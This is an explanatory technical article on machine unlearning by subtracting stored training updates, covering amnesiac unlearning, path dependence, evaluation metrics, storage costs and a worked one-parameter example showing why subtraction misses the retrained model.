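# Unlearning by withdrawing stored training updates: subtraction, replay, checkpoints and their storage costs

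## How training data enters a model and what it means to remove it

Machine unlearning is the removal of the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. The surest method is to discard the model and train a new one without those examples, but repeating the whole training run takes a lot of computation for a large model. Much of the research in this field is on methods that need less. In one family of methods, the trainer records how the model changed during training and, when a deletion request arrives, uses the record to subtract, recompute or rerun the steps that used the unwanted data.

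Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, trace the word "unlearning" to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, who wanted systems that could forget data "completely and quickly". Cao and Yang worked with simple learners that use their data only through sums and similar statistics, which makes removal easy. For example, anyone who has kept the sum and count of a list of numbers can remove one number from the average exactly, because its contribution never depended on the others. Neural networks do not learn this way, and Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, pointed out that no efficient method exists for training a complex network through such statistics. Removing data from a network therefore has to take into account how networks are trained.

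### Parameters, gradients and updates

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A small language model has around a billion. They usually start out random, and training adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones on given examples. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if only that parameter moved slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step against the gradient, and the learning rate, $\eta$, sets the size of the step. If a parameter is 2.0, its gradient entry is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the parameter moves to $2.0 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1.95$.

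Trainers rarely compute a gradient over the whole dataset. They shuffle the data, cut it into batches of perhaps 32 or 512 examples, average the gradient over one batch, take a step and go on to the next batch. One pass through all the data is an epoch. This procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and its step number $t$ is

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t$$

where $w_t$ stands for all the parameters after the step and $g_t$ for the gradient on batch $t$, taken at the parameters $w_{t-1}$. The change $\Delta_t = w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the update. Adding up the updates of all $T$ steps gives the finished model:

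$$w_T = w_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t$$

*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) starts from this formula, which holds for any training procedure that moves in steps because it only adds up the updates. If the unwanted example was in batch 1,000, subtracting $\Delta_{1000}$ from the sum removes that batch's own update but not its effect on later ones. The gradient $g_t$ depends on $w_{t-1}$, which contains every earlier update. Through this path dependence, the example also affects updates 1,001, 1,002 and all the rest, including those whose batches did not contain it.

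Language models add a complication, because their trainers mostly use a more elaborate optimizer than SGD. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

Adam then computes the update by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) gives 0.9 as a common value of $\beta_1$. At that value, a gradient still has about a third of its initial weight in $m$ ten steps later. So under Adam, an example affects later updates through both the parameters and these averages. The averages and the step counter make up the optimizer state.

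### Why deleting the record leaves its effect

A finished model does not look anything up in its training data. Deleting a document from the dataset leaves the parameters unchanged, and they still include the document's contribution to the training updates.

A single document's contribution is small but measurable. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched documents in pairs and chose one from each pair at random to add to the training data. They then compared the resulting model with the institute's own, which was trained on otherwise identical data. Among 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, one exposure raised the log-probability of the inserted document by 0.0221 per token more than that of its partner,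 which makes each token about 2 percent more probable. After both models went through the official instruction training, 89 percent of the average effect remained.

People want to remove the effects of certain training data for legal, commercial and security reasons. *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets individuals demand the erasure of their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds. These include withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. Graves and colleagues argue that erasing only the stored data does not protect the person, since attackers can extract information from the model. Whether a particular change to a model satisfies Article 17 is a legal question that depends on context.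 *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) adds copyright and licensing disputes, in which a company may have to give up text it had no right to use. Zhang, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) describe how an attacker who adds malicious examples to a training set can create a backdoor in the model, and the owner then needs to remove those examples.

### What counts as removed

The forget set is the training examples whose influence must be removed, and the retained set is the rest. Training on the retained set alone produces the retrained reference, the model researchers use to judge unlearning. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for work that aims at this reference. Teaching a chatbot to refuse questions about bomb-making may be worthwhile, but it falls outside the term because it has no defined forget set and no retrained model to match.

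The reference model, retrained without the forget set, may still classify much of that set correctly. If one photograph of a cat is removed from a training set full of cats, the retrained model will very likely still recognize that cat, and Triantafillou and colleagues stress that a properly unlearned model should too. But if the photograph had been mislabelled "chair", only a model trained on that mistake would be likely to answer "chair", so removal should change the answer. Unlearning has to remove the difference that training on the forget set made. An unlearned model that fails on every forgotten example has probably lost more than that.

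Retraining on the retained set also doesn't give a single reference model, because different random starting parameters or a different shuffle of the data produce a different model. "Exact unlearning" can therefore mean several things.

The strictest definition of removal requires the model to match the result of one specified training run bit for bit. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) uses this definition and includes the optimizer state, because two models with equal parameters but different Adam averages will diverge as soon as training continues. Since "the model trained without the forget set" could describe many different models, this definition also requires a complete specification of the run, including the order and grouping of the retained examples, the random seeds, the learning rates, and what happens in a step whose examples have all been removed.

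Bourtoule and colleagues instead compare probability distributions over models. By their definition, unlearning is exact if training and then unlearning produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the removed data. An unlearned model can therefore differ from a particular retrained one even when the unlearning is exact.

A looser standard, used in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), requires only that the unlearned model behave like the retrained one on test inputs. Equal parameters guarantee equal outputs, but the converse is false. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in which reordering the neurons inside a network, along with their connections, moves the parameters to different positions without changing any output.

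Approximate unlearning asks only for closeness to the retrained reference, by some stated measure. The best-known version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about one person's data. As *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) sets it out, two random outcomes $X$ and $Y$ are $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-indistinguishable if for every set $S$ of possible outcomes

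$$\Pr[X \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[Y \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. Let $X$ be the unlearned model and $Y$ the retrained one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no set of models is more than about 10.5 percent likelier under one procedure than under the other, and with both at zero the definition becomes exact unlearning in the distributional sense. Checking it by experiment means training many models to see how they spread, which few can afford. Researchers therefore often compare individual models.

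### Measuring how close the result comes

Verification error is the straight-line distance between the parameters of the unlearned model, $w_u$, and those of the retrained reference, $w_r$:

$$\lVert w_u - w_r \rVert_2$$

Thudi and colleagues favour this distance because, over a fixed set of inputs, reducing it also reduces an upper bound on the difference in outputs. Measuring it requires the retrained model, which is acceptable in an experiment but otherwise defeats the purpose of unlearning without retraining.

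The more serious weakness of using a retrained model as the reference is noise. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a small image-recognition network, slightly altered one copy, and trained both with identical data order and randomness. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make the two reach different solutions. The same change had much less effect when made even 0.5 percent of the way into training. Two equally valid retrained models can therefore be far apart, so a large verification error means little until the experimenter has also measured the distance between two retrained models. Accuracy comparisons are also noisy. In *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing unlearning on images, one method's accuracy gap to the retrained model averaged 49 percentage points over ten random seeds, with a standard deviation of 34.

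A membership inference attack guesses whether an example was in the training data, typically by checking whether the model's loss on that example is unusually low. If unlearning worked, the attack should do no better on the unlearned model than on the retrained reference.

These attacks are weak on language models. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, ran 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, and the best averaged an AUC of 0.68. AUC is the chance that the attack scores a random training example above a random example from outside the training data, so 0.5 is guessing. Banaei and colleagues gave their attack the twin model trained without the inserted documents, an advantage no real attacker has. With one threshold for all kinds of text and 1 percent false alarms, it caught 3.8 percent of documents that appeared once in training; the best-calibrated variant caught 31.4 percent.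 So an attack that finds nothing after unlearning might well have found nothing before it. Averages can also make an unlearning method look better than it is. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that attacks scored over a whole population underestimate the leakage that attacks on vulnerable examples reveal.

Thudi and colleagues found no sign that the two measures agree, even roughly. They tested amnesiac unlearning, Graves and colleagues' method of subtracting the updates from the affected batches. They built 27 sets of three models (original, unlearned and retrained) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images, and compared the verification error with a membership-based risk score for the removed example. If both measures tracked the same thing, the correlation would be strongly positive. It was -0.29 on CIFAR-10 and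 -0.02 on CIFAR-100, and with so few models even the larger figure is hard to distinguish from zero. The experiment covers only one unlearning method and one attack, but it is enough to show that a good score on either measure should not be treated as evidence for the other.

### What a trainer can keep

Every method based on stored history is limited by what the trainer saved while training ran. The options differ greatly in size.

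| Record | Size | Use at deletion time |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the data, random seeds, learning rates | Tiny | Run the training again without the forget set |
| Occasional checkpoints (parameters, preferably with optimizer state) | Several numbers per parameter, now and then | Restart from a point before the forget set appeared, or measure its effect afresh from an old state |
| Parameters at every step | One number per parameter per step | Recover any update, or recompute any gradient where it first arose |
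| Gradients at every step | One number per parameter per step | Together with the parameters, estimate how later steps would have gone |
| Updates, with a list of each batch's examples | One number per parameter per logged step | Subtract the affected updates |

The smallest record contains no numbers from the model. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recommends storing the exact sequence of example identifiers so that the run can be repeated later. The repeated run will match the original only if the arithmetic is identical. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which a chip adds numbers changes the last digits of the result, and different chips use different orders. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every sum for an entire language model, which lets anyone rerun a single training step on ordinary hardware and get identical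 bits. Their training cost about five times as much as an optimized run.

Checkpoints let the trainer resume partway through training instead of starting from the beginning. Bourtoule and colleagues also split the data into shards and slices so that less training follows any given example. *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that resuming from a checkpoint without its optimizer state can cause large spikes or noisy updates. Subtracting one checkpoint from the next gives the sum of the updates between them, but not the individual updates.

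The three step-by-step records of parameters, updates and gradients overlap. Subtracting the parameters at consecutive steps gives the update, and under plain SGD dividing the update by $-\eta$ gives the gradient. This division doesn't recover the gradient under Adam, because the update also contains the averaged gradients of earlier batches. All three records mix the examples in a batch because the trainer averages over them, so the record of a batch of 512 combines one unwanted example with 511 others. A trainer who still has the example and the parameters from that step can recompute the example's gradient and remove it from the average. With only the log of updates, the trainer has to withdraw the whole batch.

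## Subtracting the updates of the affected batches

A trainer who has logged every update can remove whole batches from a finished model by subtracting their updates. Graves and colleagues built amnesiac unlearning on this operation. Deletion requires only a lookup and a subtraction, which take far less computation than training.

### What the trainer logs and subtracts

During training, the trainer keeps the update from each batch and an index of which examples went into which batch. If only whole classes will be deleted, the index can list batches by class instead of by example. A trainer who knows that only certain people might ask for deletion needs to keep only the updates from batches that contain their data.

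When a request arrives, the trainer looks up every step whose batch held at least one forgotten example. If $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$ and $F$ is the forget set, the affected steps are

$$A = \{\, t : B_t \cap F \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

and the unlearned model is

$$w_u = w_T - \sum_{t \in A} \Delta_t$$

An example normally appears once per epoch, so deleting one after ten epochs means subtracting ten updates. The trainer can then stop, or fine-tune the model briefly on the retained set to restore lost accuracy. Graves and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when many batches are affected. They also acknowledge that, because of path dependence, the result differs from a model that never saw those batches.

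The updates can be subtracted in any order, so handling requests one at a time gives the same parameters as handling them together, as Becker and Liebig (2022) point out in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*. The trainer has to delete each update from the log after subtracting it, or two requests that affect the same batch would remove its update twice. Fine-tuning produces new updates from retained examples, so the trainer needs to log those updates too in case someone later asks to delete one of the examples.

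### Why the retained examples suffer

Under plain SGD, the update from a batch of $b$ examples is the average of their separate contributions:

$$\Delta_t = -\frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{i \in B_t} g_{t,i}$$

where $g_{t,i}$ is the gradient on example $i$ alone. In a batch of 64, deleting one example therefore removes 63 other terms too. Gogineni and Nadimi (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, blame these other terms for the accuracy that models lose on retained data.

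Shuffling determines how the lost contributions are spread across the other examples. If the trainer reshuffles the data every epoch, the deleted example shares a batch with different examples each time, and most of them lose only one epoch's contribution. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a more compact log that stores one sum per batch over all epochs. That version requires fixed batches, so the same 63 other examples lose everything they contributed.

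The number of updates to subtract depends on how the forgotten examples fall across the batches. Suppose a training set has $n$ examples, the trainer shuffles them into batches of $b$, and $k$ random examples have to go. A given forgotten example is in a given batch with probability $b/n$ and elsewhere with probability $1 - b/n$. If the $k$ examples fall independently, the batch escapes all of them with probability $(1-b/n)^k$. The expected share of affected batches is therefore about

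$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{b}{n}\right)^k$$

The examples are not assigned to batches quite independently, because each one takes up a place in its batch, but the error from assuming independence is negligible when batches are small compared with the dataset.

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. In batches of 64, that makes 938 updates per epoch.

| Images deleted | Share of the training set | Share of updates lost, batches of 64 | Share of updates lost, batches of 512 |
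|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| 100 | 0.17% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 66% | 99.98% |

Deleting 1.7 percent of the images thus means subtracting about two-thirds of the updates, even with the smaller batches. When the share of updates subtracted is low, it is roughly $kb/n$, so doubling the batch size doubles it. Smaller batches reduce the damage but produce more updates to store.

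If every batch contains a forgotten example, the subtraction removes every update and returns the model to $w_0$, the random parameters it had before training. Deleting a whole class can come very close to this. If a class makes up a tenth of the data, a random batch of 64 contains no examples from it with probability $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1 percent.

### The original experiments

Graves and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, using MNIST and CIFAR-100. They compared it with "naive retraining", which trains only on the retained set, and with a method that gives the unwanted examples random wrong labels and trains briefly on the altered data.

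For the membership inference test on CIFAR-100, the researchers trained 16 shadow models, which imitate the target model but have training data known to the attacker. An attack classifier learned from these models how outputs differ between training examples and other images. The researchers measured recall, the share of the targeted training examples that the attack recognized as training data. Recall was 0.975 before removal and fell to 0 after they subtracted the affected updates, without any fine-tuning. Relabelling took one epoch of training to reach 0. Naive retraining took three, with recall at 0.092 after the first and 0.059 after the second.

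They also tracked accuracy on all classes as they subtracted more batches, averaging over ten runs. Accuracy stayed close to its original level up to about 1 percent of batches, then fell quickly. On a dataset the size of MNIST with batches of 64, 1 percent corresponds to about ten deleted images. In a separate CIFAR-100 test, they subtracted about 6 percent of the batches. The model immediately stopped recognizing the target data. Its accuracy on the other data also dropped, but a little fine-tuning restored it.

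The last test used model inversion, an attack meant to reconstruct what a class looks like. It starts from a blank or slightly noisy image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the model classify it more confidently as the target class. Graves and colleagues attacked the digit 3 on MNIST. After the subtraction, the reconstructed images were dark and jumbled but still hinted at the shape of a 3. After five to ten epochs of further training without the class, the images were almost unrecognizable. The researchers judged this by eye because they had found no acceptable way to score how recognizable an image was. They concluded that the method is better suited to removing a few data points than an entire class.

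The paper gives no batch size, which makes the MNIST result hard to interpret. With random batches of 64, nearly every batch would have contained an image of the digit 3, so subtracting the updates from those batches would have undone nearly all the training. Yet the reported accuracy on the other digits fell only slightly. Either the batches were very small or the subtraction covered only part of the log.

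### Problems with the baseline and the attack

The paper describes naive retraining as training the model anew, but the runs continued from the already trained model. Recall just after the switch to the retained set was still 0.975, identical to the original model's as printed. The comparison therefore shows that subtraction lowers recall faster than continued training does. The experiment did not include a model retrained from scratch on the retained set, so it did not measure how close subtraction comes to one.

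Graves and colleagues consider naive retraining inadequate, but it also reached zero recall by its third epoch. Zero recall is therefore weak evidence that subtraction works.

A properly retrained model would not necessarily score zero either. Wu, Hashemi and Srinivasa (2022), in *PUMA*, ran a membership attack on models retrained from scratch without the removed data. On MNIST, the attack still labelled 100 percent of the removed images as training data, because the retained set contains many similar digits. On a set of German credit records, it flagged 77 percent of the removed records in one experiment and 84 percent in another.

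A better test compares the forgotten examples with unseen ones. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) sets the target at an AUC of 0.5, the level of guessing. Recall alone cannot show that a model meets this target, because an attack that labels every example "not in the training data" also has zero recall. This might happen when subtraction has damaged the model so badly that it is no longer confident about any example.

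Low accuracy on the forgotten examples is ambiguous for the same reason. In *AMUN* (2025), models retrained without a random 10 percent of their data correctly classified 94.49 percent of the removed examples and 94.33 percent of test examples. By contrast, *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) tests gradient ascent, which trains a model to increase its loss on the forget set. Accuracy on the forgotten images fell to 20 percent, but so did accuracy on the retained and test images.

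Graves and colleagues themselves warn that accuracy and attacks do not measure how much information about the deleted data is left in a model.

### Later evaluations

Becker and Liebig compared subtraction with retraining while testing a new way to measure forgetting, so they had no rival unlearning method to promote. They trained small networks on 1,000 MNIST images for 50 epochs in batches of 32, and repeated this with 20 random initializations. They subtracted updates without fine-tuning.

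| Images deleted | Expected share of updates lost | Retained accuracy after subtraction | Retained accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 28% | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 100 (the whole class) | 96% | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The formula above gives the shares in the second column. The outcome for a single image varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.21). When ten images were deleted, the subtracted models misclassified all ten, which counts as a failure because the retrained models, the reference for comparison, still classified them all correctly.

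In Becker and Liebig's test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 64, deleting one image affected about 6 percent of the updates. Subtracting those updates cut retained accuracy from 0.56 to 0.11, close to guessing among ten classes. Graves and colleagues had subtracted a similar share on CIFAR-100, and fine-tuning soon repaired the loss, so the share of affected batches does not determine the damage by itself. Becker and Liebig's datasets were tiny, and one image is a far larger share of 1,000 than of 60,000, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to large training sets.

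The researchers' new metric estimates how much information the parameters carry about the forget set. As they deleted more images, its value for the models with updates subtracted moved towards its value for the untrained network, while its value for the retrained models moved in the opposite direction. This is consistent with the fact that subtracting every update returns the parameters to $w_0$.

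To test the deletion of an entire class, Gogineni and Nadimi trained three networks on MNIST and three on OrganAMNIST, a collection of CT images of 11 organs, then subtracted the updates for class 3 without fine-tuning. Accuracy on the deleted class fell to zero in all six networks. Accuracy on the retained classes fell to 52 to 68 percent on MNIST and 10 to 17 percent on OrganAMNIST. The damage varied by class, and one MNIST network no longer recognized any of class 7 but still recognized 99.7 percent of class 9. Gogineni and Nadimi were promoting their own variant, which subtracts only part of each update and kept 94 to 98 percent accuracy on the retained MNIST digits.

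The researchers report a batch size of 128 for MNIST, so practically every random batch contains a 3. Subtracting all the affected updates should therefore have left an untrained network with about 10 percent accuracy. The OrganAMNIST results are near that level, but the MNIST results are well above it. The paper describes the forgetting as taking two to three epochs, so the researchers may have subtracted the logged updates gradually and stopped before removing them all. If so, full subtraction would have done more harm than their MNIST figures indicate.

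Zhang and colleagues found the smallest effect on performance, in a study of whether unlearning makes models less fair. They trained networks with one hidden layer on three tabular datasets (census incomes, bank marketing and criminal records) and deleted a random 1 to 20 percent of the data. Performance barely changed, although full retraining still scored better than amnesiac unlearning.

This is hard to explain by subtraction alone. If a fifth of the records are removed, even a batch of 16 has a 97 percent chance of containing at least one of them, so subtraction should leave the model almost untrained. Fine-tuning after the subtraction would explain the result. Accuracy is also a poor measure of damage on the bank data. The researchers count only 963 negative labels among the 45,211 records, so a model that gives the same answer for everyone can be right about 98 percent of the time.

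### Grouping likely deletions and logging single examples

Zhang and colleagues suggest placing the examples that people are most likely to withdraw in the same batches. If 1,000 MNIST images that will later be deleted fill 16 batches of 64, deleting them affects 1.7 percent of the updates instead of 66 percent. The trainer has to keep the group together in every epoch and correctly guess who will request deletion. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to do so, but these tendencies only roughly predict individual requests. If only one person in a grouped batch requests deletion, subtracting the batch's updates also removes the contributions of the other 63 examples.

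Wu and colleagues tested an ideal form of this remedy, in which the trainer knows the forget set in advance. They removed 20 percent of the training data, either grouped into as few batches as possible or scattered at random.

| Dataset | Accuracy before deletion (grouped / scattered) | After subtraction, grouped | After subtraction, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records | 96.5% / 96.0% | 96.1% | 35.2% |
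| German credit records | 71.5% / 75.2% | 68.5% | 36.2% |
| MNIST | 97.4% / 98.1% | 9.4% | 10.4% |

Grouping kept the small networks trained on tabular data accurate but did not help the larger network trained on MNIST. Models retrained without the same share of MNIST images reached about 97 percent accuracy. Like Gogineni and Nadimi, Wu and colleagues were presenting a competing method. They also found that amnesiac unlearning was no faster than retraining from scratch on the German credit data, so there was little reason to use it on a dataset that small.

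Another possible remedy is to log each example's contribution separately. Under plain SGD, the trainer would store $-\frac{\eta}{b}\, g_{t,i}$ for every example $i$ in the batch and later subtract only the terms that belong to the forget set. This would preserve the contributions of all retained examples, and no one would have to predict the deletion requests. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025), which uses per-example gradients for a different unlearning method, notes that PyTorch and similar software can compute them in a single forward and backward pass. But the log would be $b$ times as large as one that stores a single update per batch.

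Separating one example's contribution from the rest of the batch is also less clean in practice than in the formula. Adam divides by a running average that depends on the whole batch, so its update is not a sum of independent contributions. Networks such as ResNet-18 use batch normalization, which rescales each example's internal signals using batch statistics, so an example's gradient depends partly on the other examples in the batch.

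Gradient ascent does not need the log of stored updates. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes it as a more scalable variant of reversing those updates. It uses only the examples to be forgotten, but it computes their gradients at the final model's parameters, whereas the original updates came from gradients at the model's parameters at each earlier step.

Wu and colleagues' grouped experiment gives some idea of how much separate logging could achieve. When a batch contains only forgotten examples, subtracting its update is the same as subtracting each example's contribution separately, and it doesn't directly remove any retained example's contribution. Accuracy on MNIST still fell to the level of guessing. At least for a deletion that large, most of the damage must have come from the remaining updates, which training had computed with the withdrawn ones in place.

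## Why subtraction does not give the retrained model

For a model with a single parameter, the effect of path dependence on subtraction is easy to work out by hand.

### A one-parameter example

Suppose the model is one number, $w$, and each training step moves it halfway towards the next data point, $x_t$:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + 0.5\,(x_t - w_{t-1})$$

This is SGD with one example per batch, a learning rate of 0.5 and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_t - w)^2$. The table compares a run that starts at $w = 0$ and trains on 8, 2 and 6 with a retraining run that leaves out the 8.

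| Data point | Update, full run | $w$, full run | Update, without the 8 | $w$, without the 8 | Gap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +4 | 4 | none | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | -1 | 3 | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | +1.5 | 4.5 | +2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

The full run ends at 4.5. Subtracting the first update, 4, gives 0.5, but retraining without the 8 gives 3.5. Subtraction leaves the model 3 away from the retrained value, farther than the original model, which was only 1 away.

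Each later step halved the first update's effect, from 4 to 2 and then to 1. The second and third updates were 2 and 1 lower than in the retraining run, so together they had already cancelled 3 of the original 4. Subtraction removes the full 4 but leaves those two updates unchanged, so the result is 3 lower than the retrained model.

The error depends on how many steps came afterwards:

| Deleted point | Later steps | After subtraction | Retrained | Error after subtraction | Error if left alone |
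|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

If a fraction $p$ of an update remains at the end of training, the unmodified model differs from the retrained model by $p$ times the update, and subtracting the full update leaves a difference of $1-p$ times the update. Subtraction therefore brings the model closer to the retrained model only if more than half of the update remains.

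Other unlearning methods can also move a model further from the retrained model than it was originally. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) reports this for logistic regression, a simple classifier, with methods that raise the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retained set. It happens in this case because the two sets are correlated, so changing the model's behaviour on one also affects the other.

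### How later steps change an update's effect

An update shifts the parameters, and its lasting effect depends on how the gradients of later batches respond to that shift. The Hessian describes this response by listing how much each entry of the gradient changes when each parameter moves slightly. It is a square table with one row and one column per parameter, so a billion-parameter model has a Hessian with a billion billion entries. In the example, the Hessian is the single number 1, because moving $w$ by some amount changes the gradient by the same amount.

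Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, used the Hessian to estimate how the final model would change if one example had been missing. They wanted to find harmful training data, but the calculation applies equally to unlearning. Take two runs with the same starting parameters and the same batches, except that one run skips step $s$. Right after that step, the runs differ by $\Delta_s$. At the next step, both compute a gradient on the same batch but at different parameters, so their gradients differ by roughly the Hessian times the gap. Each run moves by $-\eta$ times its own gradient. The step therefore multiplies the gap by $(I - \eta H)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Every later step does the same with its own Hessian:

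$$w_T - w_T^{(-s)} \approx (I - \eta H_T)(I - \eta H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_{s+1})\,\Delta_s$$

Here $w_T^{(-s)}$ is the final model of the run that skipped step $s$, and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on batch $t$ at the parameters $w_{t-1}$. In the example, each factor is $1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, and $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 1$. Subtracting $\Delta_s$ treats every factor as $I$.

To remove one training example from a larger batch, the trainer replaces $\Delta_s$ with that example's share of the update. If the example appeared in several epochs, the effects add up. The formula is exact for a quadratic loss like the one in the worked example. For other losses it is an approximation, because the Hessian also changes as the parameters of the two runs diverge. Evaluating the formula requires the parameters from every step. Some unlearning methods instead estimate the result from stored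 gradients.

A step can shrink or enlarge an effect. It multiplies the effect by $1 - \eta h$ along a direction with curvature $h$, where the Hessian multiplies a small shift by $h$.

| Learning rate × curvature | Factor per step | What happens to the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Above 1 | Grows |
| 0 | 1 | Stays the same |
| Between 0 and 1 | Between 0 and 1 | Shrinks |
| Between 1 and 2 | Between -1 and 0 | Shrinks and changes sign |
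| Above 2 | Below -1 | Grows and changes sign |

Small changes at each step compound over a long run. With a learning rate of 0.01, 1,000 steps reduce an effect to about 0.00004 of its original size if the curvature is 1, and enlarge it to about 21,000 times its original size if the curvature is -1.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) proved limits on how much a gradient step can widen the gap between two training runs in *Train faster, generalize better*. If the loss is convex, meaning it never curves downwards, a small enough step cannot widen the gap. If the loss also curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, a small enough step always narrows it. *Descend or Rewind?* (2025) uses this narrowing to track how far training and retraining move apart. But neural networks have non-convex losses, where a step can widen the gap by a factor of up to $1 + \eta\beta$. Here $\eta$ is the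 step size and $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient can change.

In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) measured the combined effect of all the training steps by calculating how a small change to a network's starting parameters would alter the finished ones. The network, which learned to recognize handwritten digits, had 4,810 parameters, few enough to differentiate through its entire training. Training magnified the change along about 500 directions, in some cases by orders of magnitude, partly cancelled it along about 750, and left it almost unchanged along about 3,000.

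Subtraction would be nearly correct along those 3,000 directions, but they had almost no effect on the network's predictions for ordinary test images, and training hardly moved the parameters along them. Subtraction goes wrong along the directions that affect predictions. It removes too much where training damps an effect and too little where training magnifies it.

The effects of early updates are the hardest to predict. In one test, Kwok and colleagues imitated an extra training step on a random batch, scaled to a chosen size. At the start of training, a disturbance 0.01 percent as large as the initial weights was enough to send the network to a different solution. Halfway through, it took a disturbance of about 10 percent. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which early disturbances as small as $10^{-7}$ had substantial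 effects later. Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between runs did not grow exponentially; it would have done so if the curvature had stayed constant.

The propagation formula is also least reliable where effects grow. Belrose and Scherlis found that its linear prediction became inaccurate for larger disturbances to the starting parameters along the most magnified direction, but held across seven orders of magnitude of disturbance size along a typical unaffected direction. For non-convex losses, Hara and colleagues could prove only an error bound that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

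### Expanding the run around its starting point

Thudi and colleagues asked how much of an example's effect a trainer could remove without any log. They approximated the whole run using gradients and Hessians at the starting parameters:

$$w_T \approx w_0 - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{T} g_i(w_0) + \sum_{i=2}^{T} f_i$$

$$f_i = -\eta H_i(w_0)\left(-\eta \sum_{j<i} g_j(w_0) + \sum_{j<i} f_j\right), \qquad f_1 = 0$$

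The first sum adds the batches' gradients as if they were all computed at $w_0$, so their order doesn't matter and each example's contribution is separate. The second sum corrects for how far the parameters had moved before training reached each batch. The large bracket is the approximate movement before step $i$, and multiplying it by the Hessian gives the resulting change in the gradient. Because each $f_i$ contains all the earlier ones, the second sum depends on the order of the batches.

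In the one-parameter example, the first sum contributes $0.5 \times (8 + 2 + 6) = 8$. The second sum adds the corrections $f_2 = -2$ and $f_3 = -1.5$, which brings the total to 4.5, as before. The data point 8 contributes 4 to the first sum and -3 to the second.

Single-gradient unlearning removes an example from the first sum and ignores the second. For an example $x^*$ that training used once in each of $m$ epochs, with batches of $b$, the unlearned model is

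$$w_u = w_T + \frac{\eta m}{b}\, g_{x^*}(w_0)$$

This takes one gradient computation, requires no update log, and leaves the other examples' terms in the first sum unchanged. But it has the same weakness as subtraction. In the one-parameter example, it gives 0.5 after deleting the 8, 3.5 after deleting the 2, and 1.5 after deleting the 6. The retrained values are 3.5, 5 and 3 respectively, so none of the three results is closer to its retrained value than the original 4.5 was.

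Removing the example from the second sum as well would take far more computation. Thudi and colleagues counted only the largest terms, in which one batch's Hessian multiplies another batch's gradient. If the batch size is one and training used the example at step $s$, the example's Hessian multiplies the gradients of the $s-1$ earlier steps, and the Hessians of the $T-s$ later steps multiply its gradient. Each of these $T-1$ products takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and training computes $T$ gradients. Removing the example this way would therefore take about as much computation as retraining, and the result would still be approximate.

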